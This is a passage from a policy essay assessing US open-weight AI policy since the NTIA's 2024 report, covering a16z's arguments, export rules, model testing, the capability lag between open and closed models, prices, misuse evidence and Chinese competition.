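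They also define marginal risk more simply than the NTIA did, as the risk that openness adds beyond closed models. The agency had compared open models with other technology and earlier open releases as well. Leaving out those comparisons doesn't favour a16z, because they make it harder for a risk to count as marginal.

The firm's requests have also changed. In 2024 it asked the government not to treat open models differently from closed ones. Ramaswamy and Perault want agencies to consider signalling a preference for open tools when they buy software, and to keep the exemptions that open-source software has had from export rules. They argue that a law requiring developers to revoke licences would amount to a ban on open source, since nobody can revoke an open-source licence. They are right that an open developer could not obey such a law, but their argument depends on openness being a relevant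 difference. A difference that can justify an exemption can in principle also justify an extra duty.

Three months later, a16z signed a more candid document, NVIDIA's joint letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), along with Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and others. The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They opposed "premature restrictions", a position close to the NTIA's in 2024.

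### US policy since the report

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights. The rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The bureau's reason, which Ramaswamy and Perault quote, was that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks".

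On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, under which the NTIA had written its recommendations. In May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the export rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to leading American ones. Ramaswamy and Perault write that because of R1, lawmakers "quickly realized" the importance of American open models. Ramaswamy and colleagues had also cited R1 in March 2025. The NTIA's report may have made it easier for the administration to support open weights, but competition with China explains that support better than the agency's findings about marginal risk do.

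That competition later gave officials a reason to restrict some open models. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the administration discussed how to discourage American companies from using Chinese AI. The options included procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. The Commerce Department had also considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their technology unless the government granted a licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" that summer. As of October, the department had not listed the laboratories, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), which describes a narrower response of procurement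 limits, technical defences and support for American open models.

In April, Ramaswamy and Perault wrote of an "absence of calls for open source bans in Congress". By late July, a16z was advertising a podcast episode, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), in which the firm's co-founder discussed "the growing push to restrict open models". The dispute continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). So far a16z has got the outcome it wanted, though there is no settled consensus.

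### How much monitoring happened

The NTIA had asked the government to test leading closed models to learn what open ones would soon be able to do, and some of this has since happened. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most powerful models before release. The CHRO Association, a group of personnel executives, attributes the change of course to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials.

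According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it states that it is not intended to restrict open models after release. The review lasts up to 30 days. In *SCOOP*, Mitchell (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open weights. The government had still not published the text in October, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

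This exemption is hard to reconcile with the NTIA's reasoning. The agency wanted officials to define which models needed testing before anyone published their weights, because publication is irreversible. Yet under the framework, the government reviews only models that their developers could still withdraw. The gap would matter less if officials used tests of closed models to prepare for later open ones, as the NTIA intended. But the hacking tests are classified, so the public cannot tell whether officials do this.

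The government has also tested Chinese open models after their release. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The result is useful to someone choosing a model, but it provides little evidence of how much danger openness itself adds, because the evaluation compared Chinese models with American ones, and the American group included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

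The US followed the NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights but carried out only parts of the monitoring that was supposed to make this safe. No agency appears to have published the list of risks, indicators and thresholds at the centre of the NTIA's plan.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most published measurements of the NTIA's "policymaking runway" now come from outside the US government. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability.

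The lag is somewhat longer for hacking. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model on hacking tests was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

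These figures depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Open models' lag behind closed ones seems to have shrunk since 2024, when Withers warned that it might grow. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gave Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9 on tests where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By its estimate, open models first closed that gap with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch, though Stability AI estimated eight months. DeepSeek V3 then roughly matched GPT-4o within about seven months of GPT-4o's release.

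A short lag between closed and open models supports a16z's case on competition, because customers can soon get something close to the best closed model from another supplier. It also makes the NTIA's plan harder to carry out, since an open model now typically matches a closed one's general ability in less than half the time the agency took to produce its report.

### Prices and adoption

Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70 per cent and saved customers $25 billion. Many customers kept paying for closed models, presumably because they valued something besides price, such as reliability or slightly better performance. In September 2026 Mozilla, which favours openness, found a smaller discount. The best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower on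 a general index.

Open-weight models have been widely adopted. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, in which 40 language-model projects disclosed how they were building their models. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 trained their own from scratch, and four did both. More than half therefore relied at least partly on weights that somebody else had paid to train, which is the benefit a16z described in 2024.

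Ramaswamy and Perault write that Chinese open models reached 30 per cent "of all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025, but the study they cite, by a16z and OpenRouter, drew on traffic through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. Those customers shop around between models, so they probably use open ones more than the general public does.

Events have supported a16z's view more than the NTIA's, which was that open weights would have little effect on competition among the companies that make the most advanced models. In the ranking Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. But most of the capable open models came from China, which was not the kind of competition a16z had recommended to the US government.

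### Misuse

The evidence on hacking has become less favorable to the firm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 29 October 2026 report on how AI can exploit the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before the fixes had shipped.

The finding shows what an open model can do, but not how often criminals have used one this way. A closed model might have done the same, so the marginal risk of open weights is still unmeasured. But only the developer of a closed model could have cut off the attacker's access.

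In the joint letter NVIDIA published, a16z and the other signatories argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Such models do help defenders find flaws. In the Firefox case, though, the browser's developers already knew about the flaws, and the danger came from the delay in shipping fixes, so the better defence is to ship them faster. The result also casts doubt on Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of cyber risk from early 2024, which assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

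### Whether scepticism in Washington helped China

Ramaswamy and Perault also argue that early official scepticism "likely cast a shadow" over open development, because a company that published its weights took on a legal risk that a closed competitor avoided. They write that this shadow "played a role" in China's lead.

China's lead in open models is well established. Hedlin names models from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba among the most capable open ones, and by January 2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times from Hugging Face alone. But Ramaswamy and Perault don't show that American scepticism contributed to that lead. They offer no testimony or internal documents from companies that withheld weights because they feared new rules. They also don't offer the weaker evidence that American releases dipped while the threat of new rules was greatest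 and recovered once it passed.

The order of events mostly suggests the opposite. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) includes a timeline of key open-weight releases. Between Biden's executive order and the NTIA's report, Meta released Llama 3 and then, while California was still debating SB 1047, Llama 3.1. From the report until August 2026, the timeline lists ten Chinese releases and one American release, gpt-oss. American releases thus became rare on the list after the federal government became more favorable to open weights. The list is one lecturer's selection, and companies plan models long in advance, so a modest or delayed effect of that policy shift remains possible.

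The spread of Chinese open-weight models has other possible explanations. American companies with the best models could sell access to them and had more to lose by giving the weights away, whereas a challenger could use free weights to win users abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models to lower prices and improving abilities. An article in Lawfare likens China's open weights to the subsidised equipment its telecoms companies used to enter foreign markets. American openness may also have helped. The NTIA noted in 2024 that developers in rival countries could learn from open models, and that leading laboratories had already built comparable models on Llama 2's design.

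China may soon provide a better test of the firm's explanation. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the controls would cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, with simpler licensing for open-source exports and no limits on access through websites and apps. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly overseas. Chinese developers now face some of the uncertainty that Ramaswamy and Perault blame for holding Americans back. If these developers stop releasing the weights of their best models, the firm's explanation will look stronger.
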